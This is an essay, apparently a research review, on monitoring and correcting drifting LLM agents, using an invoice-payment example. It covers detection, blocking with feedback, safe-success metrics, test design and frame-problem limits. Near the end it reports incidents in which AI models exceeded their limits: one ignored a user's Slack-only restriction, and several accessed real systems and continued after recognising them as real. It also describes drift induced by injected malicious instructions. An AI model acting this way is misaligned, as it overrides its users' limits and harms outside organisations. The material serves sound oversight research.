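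A bug in an early version assigned clicks to the wrong one of two overlapping objects. It misattributed 96 actions in a single run and caused false reports of drift. A monitor in an accounts office could make the same mistake if its labelling function confused two invoices from one supplier.

### Correcting drift during a run

Several systems from 2026 try to detect drift early enough to correct it. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) checks whether an agent is still acting within its role, pursuing the user's goal and relying on evidence it has received. An invoice agent would fail one of these checks if it started granting approvals itself, tried to empty the queue instead of pursuing the user's goal, or cited an approval that nobody gave.

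They tested this monitor on computer use, financial questions and access to medical records. With its two larger language models, it scored above 93% on F1, which accounts for both missed drift and false alarms, and let through at least 95.8% of benign behaviour. It outperformed adapted versions of existing monitors. But the drifting runs were constructed for the test, and drift may be much rarer in real use. If 1% of runs drift and the monitor flags 4.2% of normal ones, at most about one alarm in five will be correct. When nothing outside the agent showed whether the task was complete, the monitor also did worse on runs that only looked consistent with the task.

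*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* trains a second agent to intervene. At each step, this agent makes a quick yes-or-no estimate of whether intervening could change the result. It reasons at length and writes advice only if the estimate is high enough. During training, it tries several interventions from the same point in a recorded run and compares their final results with those of runs without intervention.

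On seven question-answering benchmarks, a search agent's F1 score, which measures how well its answers overlap with the reference answers, was 42.70 alone and 49.36 with the trained steering agent, which intervened about once per task. Without training, the steering agent added only 1.84 points. Using the same supervising model with the same kind of training only for planning gave a score of about 45.9, and using it only for final verification gave about 44.9. Timing and training both seem to matter. In a system of five cooperating agents, an untrained supervisor that intervened at every handover lowered the score by 7.14 points, while a trained one raised it by 5.34.

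Some of the gain may not come from correcting drift, because the supervisor was a stronger model than the search agent and its advice may simply have helped with the question. A similar doubt applies to *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), which reports that automatic drift prevention increased task completion by up to 34 percentage points. That figure is the best result among several small models, from an experiment the paper calls preliminary.

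The content of a correction may matter more than its timing. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) studied simulated students who gradually stopped behaving like their assigned characters. Repeating a fixed reminder when a monitor detected drift worked no better than repeating it on a schedule. Instructions about the specific behaviour that had changed were associated with the largest reduction in drift, although the students still drifted in every condition. The result suggests that a specific message such as "invoice 9 has no approval" is better than a general one such as "remember your instructions", though keeping a character differs from pursuing a goal. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) also uses specific reminders. A memory agent checks in at fixed intervals and either reminds the acting agent of one forgotten requirement or stays silent.

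Blocking is stronger than reminding, but it suits fewer cases. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) concludes that enforcing a stored record of the task helps when failures are common and the record is enough to identify them. Enforcement can hurt when the right action depends on a judgement that can't be made from the record. A monitor can therefore block payment of an unapproved invoice, but it should let the agent or a person decide whether a supplier's ambiguous email amounts to a dispute.

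Once an agent has drifted for several steps, its history may keep pulling it off course. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to work backwards through the run, find where the drift began and delete the messages from that point on. They caused the drift by inserting a malicious instruction, either once or in a place where the agent would read it again, such as its mailbox. In the second case, the model also writes a warning for the restarted agent.

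| Agent and source of drift | No drift | Drift, no recovery | Small recovery model | Recovery by the agent's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instruction inserted once | 35.3% | 0% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, instruction still present | 42.5% | 0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, instruction still present | 20.0% | 0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

The percentages measure goal completion on 40 tasks, which is too few to conclude anything from 45.0% being higher than the result without drift. Recovery clearly helped, but another system had to supply the point where the drift was suspected to have started, and finding that point may be the hardest part with a real agent. The agents in these tests had also only read data before recovery began. If a drifting agent has changed anything, El Hamraoui and colleagues' system refers the case to a person, because deleting messages from the agent's history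 doesn't reverse actions such as payments.

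## Responding to alarms and testing the monitor

An alarm about invoice 7 is useful only if the response prevents a duplicate payment and gets the agent back to work. Each kind of fault needs its own response:

| What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|
| False belief: the agent takes invoice 7 to be unpaid | Add the bank's record, with its source and time, to the agent's context and have it plan again |
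| Changed goal: the agent is trying to close the batch by five | Restate the assigned goal and name the invoices it still covers |
| Wrong choice: the agent's reasoning names invoice 7, but its call pays invoice 8 | Reject the call and have the agent choose again |
| Wrong account of progress: the agent reports that it is done while invoice 7 is outstanding | Recompute the list of approved, unpaid invoices and send it to the agent |
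| Failed action: the bank rejects the account number | Look up the number in the supplier register, then replan |
| Harm already done: the company has paid invoice 7 twice | Hold further payments to the supplier, ask the bank to reverse the duplicate and alert a person |

The monitor often can't identify which fault caused an alarm. It can first hold the payment and give the agent the relevant facts, since the agent's next action helps distinguish a false belief from a changed goal.

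*AIR* (2026) organises the whole process as incident response, in which the system detects a problem, contains it, recovers and prevents a recurrence. For invoice 7, prevention could mean giving the agent access to the bank feed.

Undoing an action rarely restores the earlier state completely. A bank may refuse to reverse a payment, and nobody can recall an email that gave confidential prices to the wrong supplier. For calls that may time out, *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records a reservation before it sends each call. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place, so the agent can't use the same approval twice.

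Some alarms should go to a person. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a check can pass a call, block it or return corrective feedback. When the agent runs out of retries, the system blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history, including the feedback. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) suggests warning without blocking the action when the evidence is weak.

### Why blocking alone leads to another attempt

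Suppose the monitor blocks the payment of invoice 7 and returns only "payment not allowed". The agent still believes that the invoice is approved and unpaid, and its instructions still require it to pay every approved invoice. It therefore has reason to try again, and might change the amount, use a different payment tool or combine invoice 7 with another invoice.

Each new attempt is another chance for the monitor to miss the problem. If it catches 90% of bad attempts and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five bad attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%. Telling the agent "The bank shows that a colleague paid invoice 7 at 10:02" removes its reason for trying again.

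Sankar and colleagues used τ²-bench to measure the effect of such messages on five Qwen models. Their monitor checked each tool call against formal rules. In one condition it told the agent only that the call hadn't run, and in another it also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

| Result | No monitor | Block only | Block with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | None | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | Not applicable | 5.5% | 9.1% |
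| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Blocking actions without feedback significantly reduced task completion. With feedback, the drop was small enough to be due to chance. The low recovery rates look worse than they are, because some of the denied actions, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, should never happen.

Feedback can also include the next step. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that names a missing prerequisite or suggests corrected arguments when it blocks a call. It also rejects the agent's attempt to finish while a required action is outstanding. *Environment Steering* (2026) returns the rule the call broke and the data from which the agent should derive the arguments, then checks the revised call and the origin of its data. If an invoice agent took an account number from an email, this kind of message would direct it to the supplier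 register.

Poorly worded advice can make an agent give up. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected tool errors while agents created issues and reports in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, and compared specific recovery advice with a neutral message offering one more turn. With GPT-4o mini, the advice lowered the full success rate from 65.7% to 57.4%. In all 20 cases where the agent succeeded only with the neutral message, the fault was a rate limit of one or five seconds, and the advised agent called no more tools and reported that the task was incomplete.

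The advice had included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if any required step remained blocked. This may be why the agents stopped, but Gupta couldn't isolate the cause. A later version listed which actions had gone through and included advice on the next step. On six related tasks, it led to a correct final state in 161 of 192 planned runs, compared with 142 for the neutral message. A monitor for the invoice agent should therefore specify whether a block is temporary and whether the agent should continue with the other invoices.

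### The verifier tax and safe success

The share of bad actions that a monitor blocks doesn't show whether the agent then does its job properly. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured this with the *safe success rate*:

SSR = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *R*ᵢ (1 − *V*ᵢ).

Here *n* is the number of runs, *R*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* ends in the correct state and 0 otherwise, and *V*ᵢ is 1 if the run contains at least one safety violation and 0 otherwise. A run counts toward the SSR only if it is correct and free of violations. If an invoice agent finishes 80 of 100 batches correctly but pays an unapproved invoice in 30 of those 80, its success rate is 80% and its SSR is 50%.

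The study used airline and retail tasks from τ-bench and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Some agents acted directly. For others, a verifier checked each action before it ran. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt. When it rejected an action, the agent received the reason and could try again, but after three rejections in one turn, the agent's last proposed action ran anyway.

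The headline result is that the verifier blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly in most settings. The 94% comes from one model on retail tasks. SSR was below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, task type and agent design. The table compares agents that acted directly with those whose verifier had the policy in its prompt:

| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | SSR, no verifier | Success, verifier | SSR, verifier |
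|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

These results show that a verifier can have a high blocking rate even when there is almost no safe success. They aren't evidence that blocking reduces safe success, because SSR was just as low or lower without the verifier. Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" to mean the extra computation and longer conversations, including 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues use the term for the gap between blocked actions and safe tasks.

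A mismatch between the verifier and the scoring probably explains much of the gap. The scoring counted searches with made-up identifiers as violations, but the verifier's prompt required it to approve every search for a customer's identity. More than 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail violations involved made-up identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated database accepted this, and the agent completed the task. A verifier following the prompt would have approved this search.

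The agents also often failed even without rejections or tool errors. Agents with a verifier succeeded in 21.3% of runs with neither, 18.7% of runs with only rejections, and 7.7% of runs with both. The last rate may be lower partly because harder tasks cause more rejections and tool errors.

In 28 runs the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, for the same reason each time, and only one of those runs succeeded. More retries wouldn't have helped much, so it makes more sense to involve a person after two or three identical rejections than to allow ten.

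Blocking rates should be reported with SSR because a monitor can block every bad action by blocking everything. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) makes the same point about agents that verify a remembered fact before acting on it, since an agent that refuses every action avoids both the harm and the work of verification. In a second test by Sankar and colleagues, a monitor that allowed agents only to read data cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the completion rate of legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%.

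SSR does not distinguish runs that only leave the task unfinished from runs that contain a violation. A batch with one invoice left unpaid and a batch with a duplicate payment both score zero, although the duplicate may cost much more. A company should therefore also report how many failed runs contained violations. It should give every figure for the same agent with and without the monitor.

### How many alarms are right

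Most alarms are false when faults are rare, as in the earlier examples of a probe and a drift monitor. To see how much each error rate matters, suppose 1% of 10,000 runs contain a fault, and the monitor catches 90% of faulty runs but also flags 2% of sound ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound runs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

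Only 90 of the 288 alarms (31%) are right. Catching every fault would raise that share only to 34%, because the 198 false alarms would remain. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise it to 48%. If 0.1% of runs were faulty, about 4% of the original monitor's alarms would be right.

A 31% chance of a fault can justify holding a payment. Using the earlier figures of $100 for a duplicate payment and $20 for a late fee, ignoring an alarm costs about $31 on average, while holding the payment costs about $14. A response that costs $200, such as cancelling the whole batch, needs stronger evidence.

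A second check can provide that evidence. If a bank query confirms 95% of the real faults and 5% of the false alarms, and its errors are independent of the monitor's, about 95 alarms remain and 90% of them are real faults.

A false-alarm rate should also specify whether it is per check or per run. A monitor that wrongly flags 2% of checks will flag 33% of sound runs if it makes 20 independent checks per run, so it is worse than the one above even though its rate sounds as good. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents against manipulative conversations, one guard blocked something in 2.6% of benign runs and another did so in 24.7%. The second guard never approved a legitimate call in 101 benign runs, and 100 of those runs failed.

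The same benchmark's results for blocked runs are more hopeful. With the first guard, 91.7% of these runs still reached the state the benchmark defines as safe, compared with 64.6% with the second. These figures aren't directly comparable with SSR, because reaching a safe state during an attack may only require the agent to refuse.

### A test plan

Live runs are a poor way to measure missed faults. In the example above, only 10 of 9,712 unflagged runs contain a fault, so an audit of 100 of them has about a 10% chance of finding one. The company needs to create faults deliberately in a simulated office.

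| Fault | How to create it | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | A colleague pays invoice 7 after the agent queries the ledger | The simulator's payment records |
| Changed goal | An unauthorised email asks the agent to close the batch by five | The original instruction and the list of people who can change it |
| Wrong choice | Test software changes the invoice number after the agent has finished reasoning | The number before and after the change |
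| Wrong account of progress | Test software marks an unpaid invoice as done in the agent's tally | The goal condition, recomputed from the simulator |
| Failed action | The bank times out, sometimes before moving the money and sometimes after | Whether the money moved |

Creating the conditions for a fault doesn't guarantee that one occurs. For example, an agent may ignore the unauthorised email, in which case the monitor is right not to raise an alarm. Testers should check that the fault occurred before they count a miss. They should also match every faulty run with a clean run, as in Gupta's study, so that the test measures false alarms under the same conditions.

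*Independent ground truth* means correct answers that come from a source other than the monitor's own labels. The simulator's stored state is usually the best source. Language-model judges can make mistakes. Sankar and colleagues audited 88 runs that a judge had flagged and found, for example, that the judge had marked 18 valid roaming activations as wrong because it missed records showing that the phone was abroad.

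Gupta wrote a second scoring program that shared no code with the first, and the two agreed on all 1,879 primary outcomes that he could score. That makes a scoring bug less likely, but both programs used the same recorded observations, so a recording error could make both wrong. He also scored the steps along the way. In 318 of those runs, the agent reached the correct state but failed the full requirements, usually because it had skipped required checks.

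In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), an agent passes a case only if it establishes every necessary fact before taking a consequential action. The best of ten combinations of model and agent software passed 67.2% of cases. An invoice agent that pays first and checks the approval afterwards should fail such a test even if the approval turns out to be valid.

The remaining measurements are:

- *Detection delay.* Record the steps and minutes from the fault to the alarm, and the share of faults detected before the harmful action. An average delay leaves out missed faults. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 faults but only 60 before the money moves, it can prevent at most 60% of the losses.
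- *False alarms per run.* Count both the sound runs with at least one alarm and the average number of alarms per run. A monitor with no false alarms in 150 sound runs could still have a false-alarm rate of about 2%.
- *Overhead.* Compare time, tokens and outside queries with and without the monitor, including the slowest runs. One of Sah and colleagues' agents used 130,000 tokens per run on average, but more than 350,000 in the costliest 5% of runs.
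- *Unfamiliar tasks.* Set the alarm threshold on one group of tasks and test it on another, with new suppliers, document formats and kinds of fault. Repeat the test whenever the company changes the agent's model.

The company should report test results as ranges as well as single figures. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 faults created for a test, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 83% and 94%. The company should also report results separately for each kind of fault, because a monitor could catch 90% of faults overall while finding every false belief and hardly any changed goals.

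After these tests, the company can run the monitor on live work without letting it block anything, to see how many alarms staff would have to handle. At five minutes each, the 288 alarms in the example would take 24 hours of work.

### How strong the published evidence is

Few published results would satisfy this plan. Dantas and colleagues searched for studies in May 2026 and looked less formally for newer work up to the end of August. They graded nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine with four levels of certainty. "Very low" means that the reported figure probably differs substantially from what more and larger studies would find.

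None of the nine claims was rated "high". The two rated "moderate" are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and that language models write grammatically valid temporal-logic formulas more than 90% of the time. Neither is about how well a monitor works. The other seven were rated "very low", including those about perfect rule compliance in closed domains, ProbGuard's early warnings, the verifier tax and the low accuracy of machine-written PDDL.

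These grades may be too high. Every claim started at "high" and lost a level for each type of weakness, such as relying on one study or a narrow simulation. Standard GRADE starts observational studies at "low", and Dantas and colleagues advise readers who prefer that approach to lower every rating by one level.

The review has weaknesses too. One person did the original screening. Three of the authors later screened a repeated search and agreed well with one another, but they found 11 relevant studies missing from the review and judged three included ones to be outside its scope. The review states the verifier-tax claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR", which the original results don't support. It also reports that no included study measured the effect on task time, although Kamath and colleagues measured it for Agent-C.

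A correct rule checker will block an unapproved payment in any office, so a very low rating doesn't mean that monitors don't work. But we don't know how often the checker's rules and labels will be right in a particular office, or how much useful work the agent will still complete. The results from Sankar and colleagues are encouraging about how much work gets done, but they come from one family of models and simulated customers, so a company still needs its own tests.

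### A deployed case at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a monitor in actual use. The company had given some staff access to an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one case, a user told the model to post results only to Slack, but it followed the instructions of the benchmark it was working on and published them on GitHub. OpenAI paused access after several such incidents.

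The company then added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. Checking actions one at a time had not been enough, because each could look acceptable even when the sequence led to a result the user would not have approved. When the monitor detects a problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the run and let it continue if the alarm is false.

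OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. It may have been rated low-severity partly because of that luck, so a company that grades missed faults should consider what an action could have done as well as what it did.

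OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published its account. It made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has continued to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The account gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate, delay or overhead, so outsiders can't compare the monitor with others or tell how much each change contributed. The replays were also inexact because the model didn't always attempt the same actions again.

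## What an explicit model leaves out

Tests in a simulated office cover only the facts and faults their designers thought to include, and the monitor's action model has the same limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, researchers have more or less solved the technical frame problem, which is how to state concisely what an action leaves unchanged. Successor state axioms are one solution, but they work only if an engineer has listed every cause of every change. That is hard because actions have indirect effects and can fail for countless reasons. The engineer also has to choose which facts to model.

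### Indirect effects

Suppose the agent pays an approved invoice, the payment overdraws the company's account, and the bank blocks the payroll in response. The agent has followed every rule about invoices. An action model that covers only invoices would not predict the effect on the payroll. The *ramification problem* is how to represent such indirect effects without listing them all in the description of every action.

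An obvious approach is to write the dependency as a constraint that must hold in every state:

*blocked* ≡ *overdrawn* ∧ ¬*agreed*,

where *agreed* means that the bank has agreed to an overdraft. The payment makes *overdrawn* true. If there is no overdraft agreement, the constraint no longer holds, so the model has to change another fact. Making *blocked* true fixes the problem, but so does making *agreed* true, as if overspending had caused the bank to grant an overdraft. Each repair changes one fact, so a preference for small changes can't decide between them.

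*Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) describes an electric circuit with the same structure, in which a light is on if and only if two switches are closed. If the second switch is already closed, closing the first should turn on the light, but the formula would also hold if the second switch sprang open instead. The formula doesn't specify what causes what, though it still lets anyone who sees the first switch closed and the light off infer that the second switch is open.

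Other researchers reached similar conclusions. In *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, McCain and Turner (1995) accept a new state only if the changes are minimal and each has a cause. Van Belleghem, Denecker and Theseider Dupré (2002) described the need for explicit causal laws as generally acknowledged.

Thielscher adds the missing direction with *causal relationships*, such as:

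*overdrawn* causes *blocked* if ¬*agreed*.

A monitor using this method would first apply the payment's direct effects and treat the result as provisional. It would then apply causal relationships one at a time until every constraint held. The method handles long chains of indirect effects because one effect can trigger another.

The method also records which facts have just changed, because the same provisional state can need different repairs. Suppose a payment can't be both scheduled and on hold. Putting a scheduled payment on hold should remove it from the schedule, while scheduling a held payment should lift the hold. Both actions first produce the same impossible state, so the method needs the record of changes to determine which fact to correct.

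Describing effects with causal relationships takes far fewer statements than listing every effect. Thielscher considers a switch shared by *n* circuits, each with its own second switch and bulb. Listing every result of toggling the shared switch takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ action laws, or 2,048 for ten circuits. Causal relationships describe the same results with two statements per circuit, or 20 in total. With complete lists, a new constraint can also force the engineer to rewrite every action law.

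The drawback of an explicit model is that someone has to know which facts can influence which others. Software can generate causal relationships from the constraints, but only if it has this information. If nobody specifies that the account balance affects the payroll, the monitor will predict that the payroll is safe.

The engineer also has to separate indirect effects from later events. As an informal guide, Thielscher counts everything that happens until someone has a chance to act as one step. If a payment on Tuesday causes the bank to block the payroll immediately, the block is an indirect effect and belongs to the same step as the payment. The missing wages on Friday are a later event, because someone could move money into the account on Wednesday. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm about the block without waiting for payday.

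### Conditions nobody listed

A payment can also fail for reasons missing from the model. The supplier may have closed its account, or the agent's login may have expired. The *qualification problem* is that the list of conditions for an action to succeed has no natural end.

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Dennett quotes John McCarthy's illustration using a well-known puzzle, in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. An awkward solver suggests using a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When he hears the standard solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. Adding a sentence about oars doesn't end the objections, because he can then bring up sea monsters.

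The main formal treatment replaces the endless list with one general condition:

*funds* ∧ ¬*abnormal*(*i*) → the bank accepts the payment of invoice *i*.

Separate rules describe known abnormalities, such as a closed account. McCarthy's *circumscription* assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. Reiter's *default logic* has rules for drawing a conclusion unless there is evidence against it. Both are *non-monotonic*, meaning that a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. If the bank reports that a supplier has closed its account, the monitor withdraws its prediction that the payment will succeed.

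This flexibility requires more computation, because each conclusion depends on the absence of evidence against it, and the monitor has to recheck its conclusions as new facts arrive. Minimising the wrong thing can also give absurd results, as the Yale shooting example showed. And the monitor still treats any unlisted problem as normal. Dennett sees these logics as possible parts of a solution and notes that nobody claims they are complete.

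The qualification problem is less serious for a monitor than for a planner, because the monitor can read the bank's response after each payment. It can record that the bank rejected a payment without knowing why. Before a payment, it can use a failure rate that covers all causes together, such as the 5% in the earlier timeout example. McCarthy doubted that probability could capture abnormality, since nobody can say how likely it is that the river in the missionaries and cannibals puzzle has a bridge. A company with thousands of recorded payments can estimate a failure rate, but that rate won't reflect causes that haven't occurred yet.

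### How to tell what is relevant

Dennett uses the term "frame problem" for a broader difficulty, which he illustrates with three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out. It knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but doesn't realise that pulling the wagon out will also bring out the bomb.

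The designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. The bomb explodes just after the robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can label side effects as relevant or irrelevant, but it is still listing thousands of irrelevant ones when its bomb goes off.

The first robot missed an indirect effect. The other two ran out of time because they had to examine each possibility before they could ignore it. Dennett argues that better knowledge wouldn't have saved them. A robot that knew the exact probability of every effect would still have to find the one about the bomb among countless others, such as how likely the wheels are to make a noise.

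Fodor's *Modularity of Mind* (1983) distinguishes specialised mental systems, or modules, from general processes such as thinking and forming beliefs. He writes that cognitive science had made almost no progress on the general processes, possibly because they aren't modular. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his argument, anything could be relevant to the consequences of an action, just as any finding could bear on a scientific theory. Any boundary drawn in advance could therefore exclude something relevant.

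An accounts office faces this problem too. Suppose an email announces that the company will leave its building at the end of the month. The email doesn't mention invoices, but it affects invoice 9 if that invoice is for cleaning the building next year. A search engine could quickly find every document that mentions both the building and cleaning, but someone or something first has to think of searching for those words.

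One reply is the "sleeping dog" strategy, which Drew McDermott described in 1987. Like STRIPS, a program that uses it updates only the facts that an action is known to change, so the program can't check whether it has missed any. The first robot could have followed this strategy and still brought out the bomb.

Another reply is that people overlook things too, so a machine doesn't have to be perfect. Dennett suggests that people stay out of trouble partly by remembering others' mistakes and checking their progress often. Fodor objects that this doesn't explain how anyone decides what to consider. His objection seems fair about minds, but it matters less in engineering, where a company can choose which facts the monitor considers, measure what it misses and adjust the choice. A rule that payments need approval, for example, already specifies which facts to check.

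According to Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, Hubert Dreyfus held that the frame problem arises partly from assuming that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour. A robot that reacts directly to its surroundings has no database to update. However, Dreyfus thought that early robots of this kind avoided the problem without solving it, because they responded only to fixed features of their environment. A monitor can't avoid it this way, because it needs an explicit estimate of the facts to compare with the agent's beliefs.

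Lormand (1998) is more sceptical, arguing in *Frame Problem* that philosophers have used one name for several objections that are only superficially related. Separating these objections is useful here because a list of causes can fix a model that misses an indirect effect, but it doesn't help a monitor identify which emails matter.

### Whether learned models avoid the problem

Language models may seem to avoid the frame problem altogether, since they learn from text and nobody has to list the relevant facts for them. A current model that read about the first robot's plan would very probably point out that the bomb is on the wagon. It might also connect the office move with the cleaning invoice. This is progress on the problem that made the second and third robots fail.

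But learned models can still change facts that an action didn't affect. In the earlier experiment with boxes, for example, removing a pill from one box often made the model omit a pill that was still in another. Newer models probably do better, but the results show that learning from text doesn't automatically remove the problem.

A monitor can't be sure that a language model has found all the relevant facts, even if the model usually does. An engineer can read the list of causes in a successor state axiom and notice that credit notes are missing. When a language model answers that nothing else is relevant, the engineer has no comparable list to inspect. The engineer can ask the model to explain its answer, but the explanation may not reflect how the model reached it.

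The company can test the model, but tests only estimate its error rate. If the model misses nothing in 300 representative emails, its true miss rate could still be about 1%, or ten emails a month for an office that receives 1,000 a month. The error rate may be much higher in unusual situations, as it was for the chess models that rarely made illegal moves until an adversary chose the positions.

A sensible compromise is to let the language model add checks but never remove them. If it flags the email about the office move, the monitor holds invoice 9 until a person has looked at it. If it finds nothing relevant, the monitor still checks the approval log and the bank, so the company is no worse protected when the model misses an email than it would be without the model.

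### Changes the monitor has no fluent for

In Thielscher's theory, a state assigns true or false to each fluent in a fixed, finite set. If every fluent has the same value in two situations, a monitor that represents states this way can't distinguish them, so it can't flag a change from one to the other.

A missing fluent is a different problem from partial observability. After a payment times out, the monitor has a fluent for "invoice 7 is paid" but not enough evidence to determine its value. When the fluent is missing, the evidence may already be in the inbox, and collecting more won't help.

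Suppose two suppliers, Alder Print and Birch Paper, merge. The new company reissues some unpaid invoices under new numbers and moves all payments to a single bank account. The monitor still treats Alder and Birch as separate suppliers, and it has no fluent for two invoices covering the same delivery.

| What happens | Monitor's result | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| A manager approves invoice 7 and its reissue, invoice 12, and the agent pays both | No duplicate, because *n*(7) = 1 and *n*(12) = 1 | The company has paid twice for one delivery |
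| The agent pays Birch's invoice 8 into the new account | Violation, because this isn't Birch's registered account | The payment is correct |
| The agent pays $6,000 to Alder and $7,000 to Birch in a month when the limit is $10,000 per supplier | Both totals are within the limit | One supplier has received $13,000 |

The monitor misses two problems and raises one false alarm, although it has labelled every event correctly.

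The agent may also divide the world differently from the monitor's model. After reading about the merger, it might record that "Alder Birch has no unpaid invoices". The monitor has no supplier of that name, so its software can't translate the entry directly. If the software translates the entry as a claim about Alder alone, it will check a belief that the agent doesn't hold. A probe trained on the old list of suppliers has a similar problem.

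This problem can arise in any vocabulary. Fodor invented the term "fridgeon", which applies to every particle in the universe whenever his fridge is on, so switching off the fridge changes a fact about every particle. The assumption that most facts persist holds only if the facts are chosen sensibly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open what principle should guide that choice. A sensible choice can also stop being sensible, as treating Alder and Birch as separate suppliers did when they merged.

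An engineer can repair the model by using the delivery instead of the invoice number to identify duplicates. But the monitor also needs a record of which deliveries the company has already paid for. If it stored only a payment count for each invoice, that information is gone, which is a good reason to keep the original records. The monitor should also report events and beliefs that it can't translate, since a sudden increase in them may mean that its vocabulary is out of date. These reports wouldn't include invoice 12, because it looks like any other invoice.

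### Monitoring the model's own assumptions

Some gaps in a model show up as broken assumptions. In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) give a model checker and a runtime monitor the same model of the environment. The model checker uses it before deployment to prove that the agent behaves properly, and the monitor uses it during a run to check that the environment behaves as the proof assumed.

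Their example is a cruise-control agent that receives four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. Without assumptions, all 16 combinations are possible. The researchers assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never accelerates and brakes at the same time, which leaves 10 combinations. These assumptions cut the time needed to prove a property about safe driving and braking from about 20 minutes to under 5, and the number of states from 949 to 355.

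They then changed the agent so that it could no longer override the driver. The property still held under the assumptions but not in general, because a driver who kept accelerating in unsafe conditions could prevent the car from braking. In a motorway simulator, this could cause a crash. The monitor logged an error when the driver accelerated unsafely and identified the broken assumption.

Such a monitor can detect that a proof no longer applies and hand control to a person or a failsafe system, but the warning may come too late to prevent a crash. During testing, engineers can use these warnings to revise their assumptions and repeat the proof.

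But the monitor can check only assumptions about facts in its model. The cruise-control model has no fact for ice. If the car's sensors report that an icy road is safe and the driver accelerates, the model allows the combination, so the monitor raises no alarm. Similarly, the invoice agent's monitor can't check that every invoice covers a different delivery unless its model includes facts about deliveries. An engineer who had thought to add those facts would probably have written the duplicate-payment rule correctly in the first place.

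Tracking surprising observations helps a little. After the merger, the bank feed might show many payments to an account with no history. Their low probability under the model would suggest that it no longer fits, but a person would still have to discover the merger.

### A simulation connected to real systems

Even an assumption that is easy to express can fail unnoticed if nobody checks it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes such a case. Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could find hidden information on simulated networks. The prompts stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that provided the environment, the models did have internet access, and neither company knew.

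Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The systems belonged to three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April. The company's account describes what each model took its surroundings to be:

| Model | What it took the targets to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Part of the exercise at first; later it recognised that the system was real | Continued in all four runs |
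| Claude Mythos 5, one run | It considered whether it was on the real internet, then decided that everything was simulated | Continued |
| Internal research model, one run | Simulated for most of the run, then real | Stopped |

In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The account later gives this explanation for every run in which a model recognised a real system and continued, but it doesn't describe the reasoning in Opus 4.7's other two runs. Mythos 5 recognised that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it took the year on the systems' clocks, 2026, as a sign of staging. It never reconsidered, and it interpreted later activity by outsiders as scripted.

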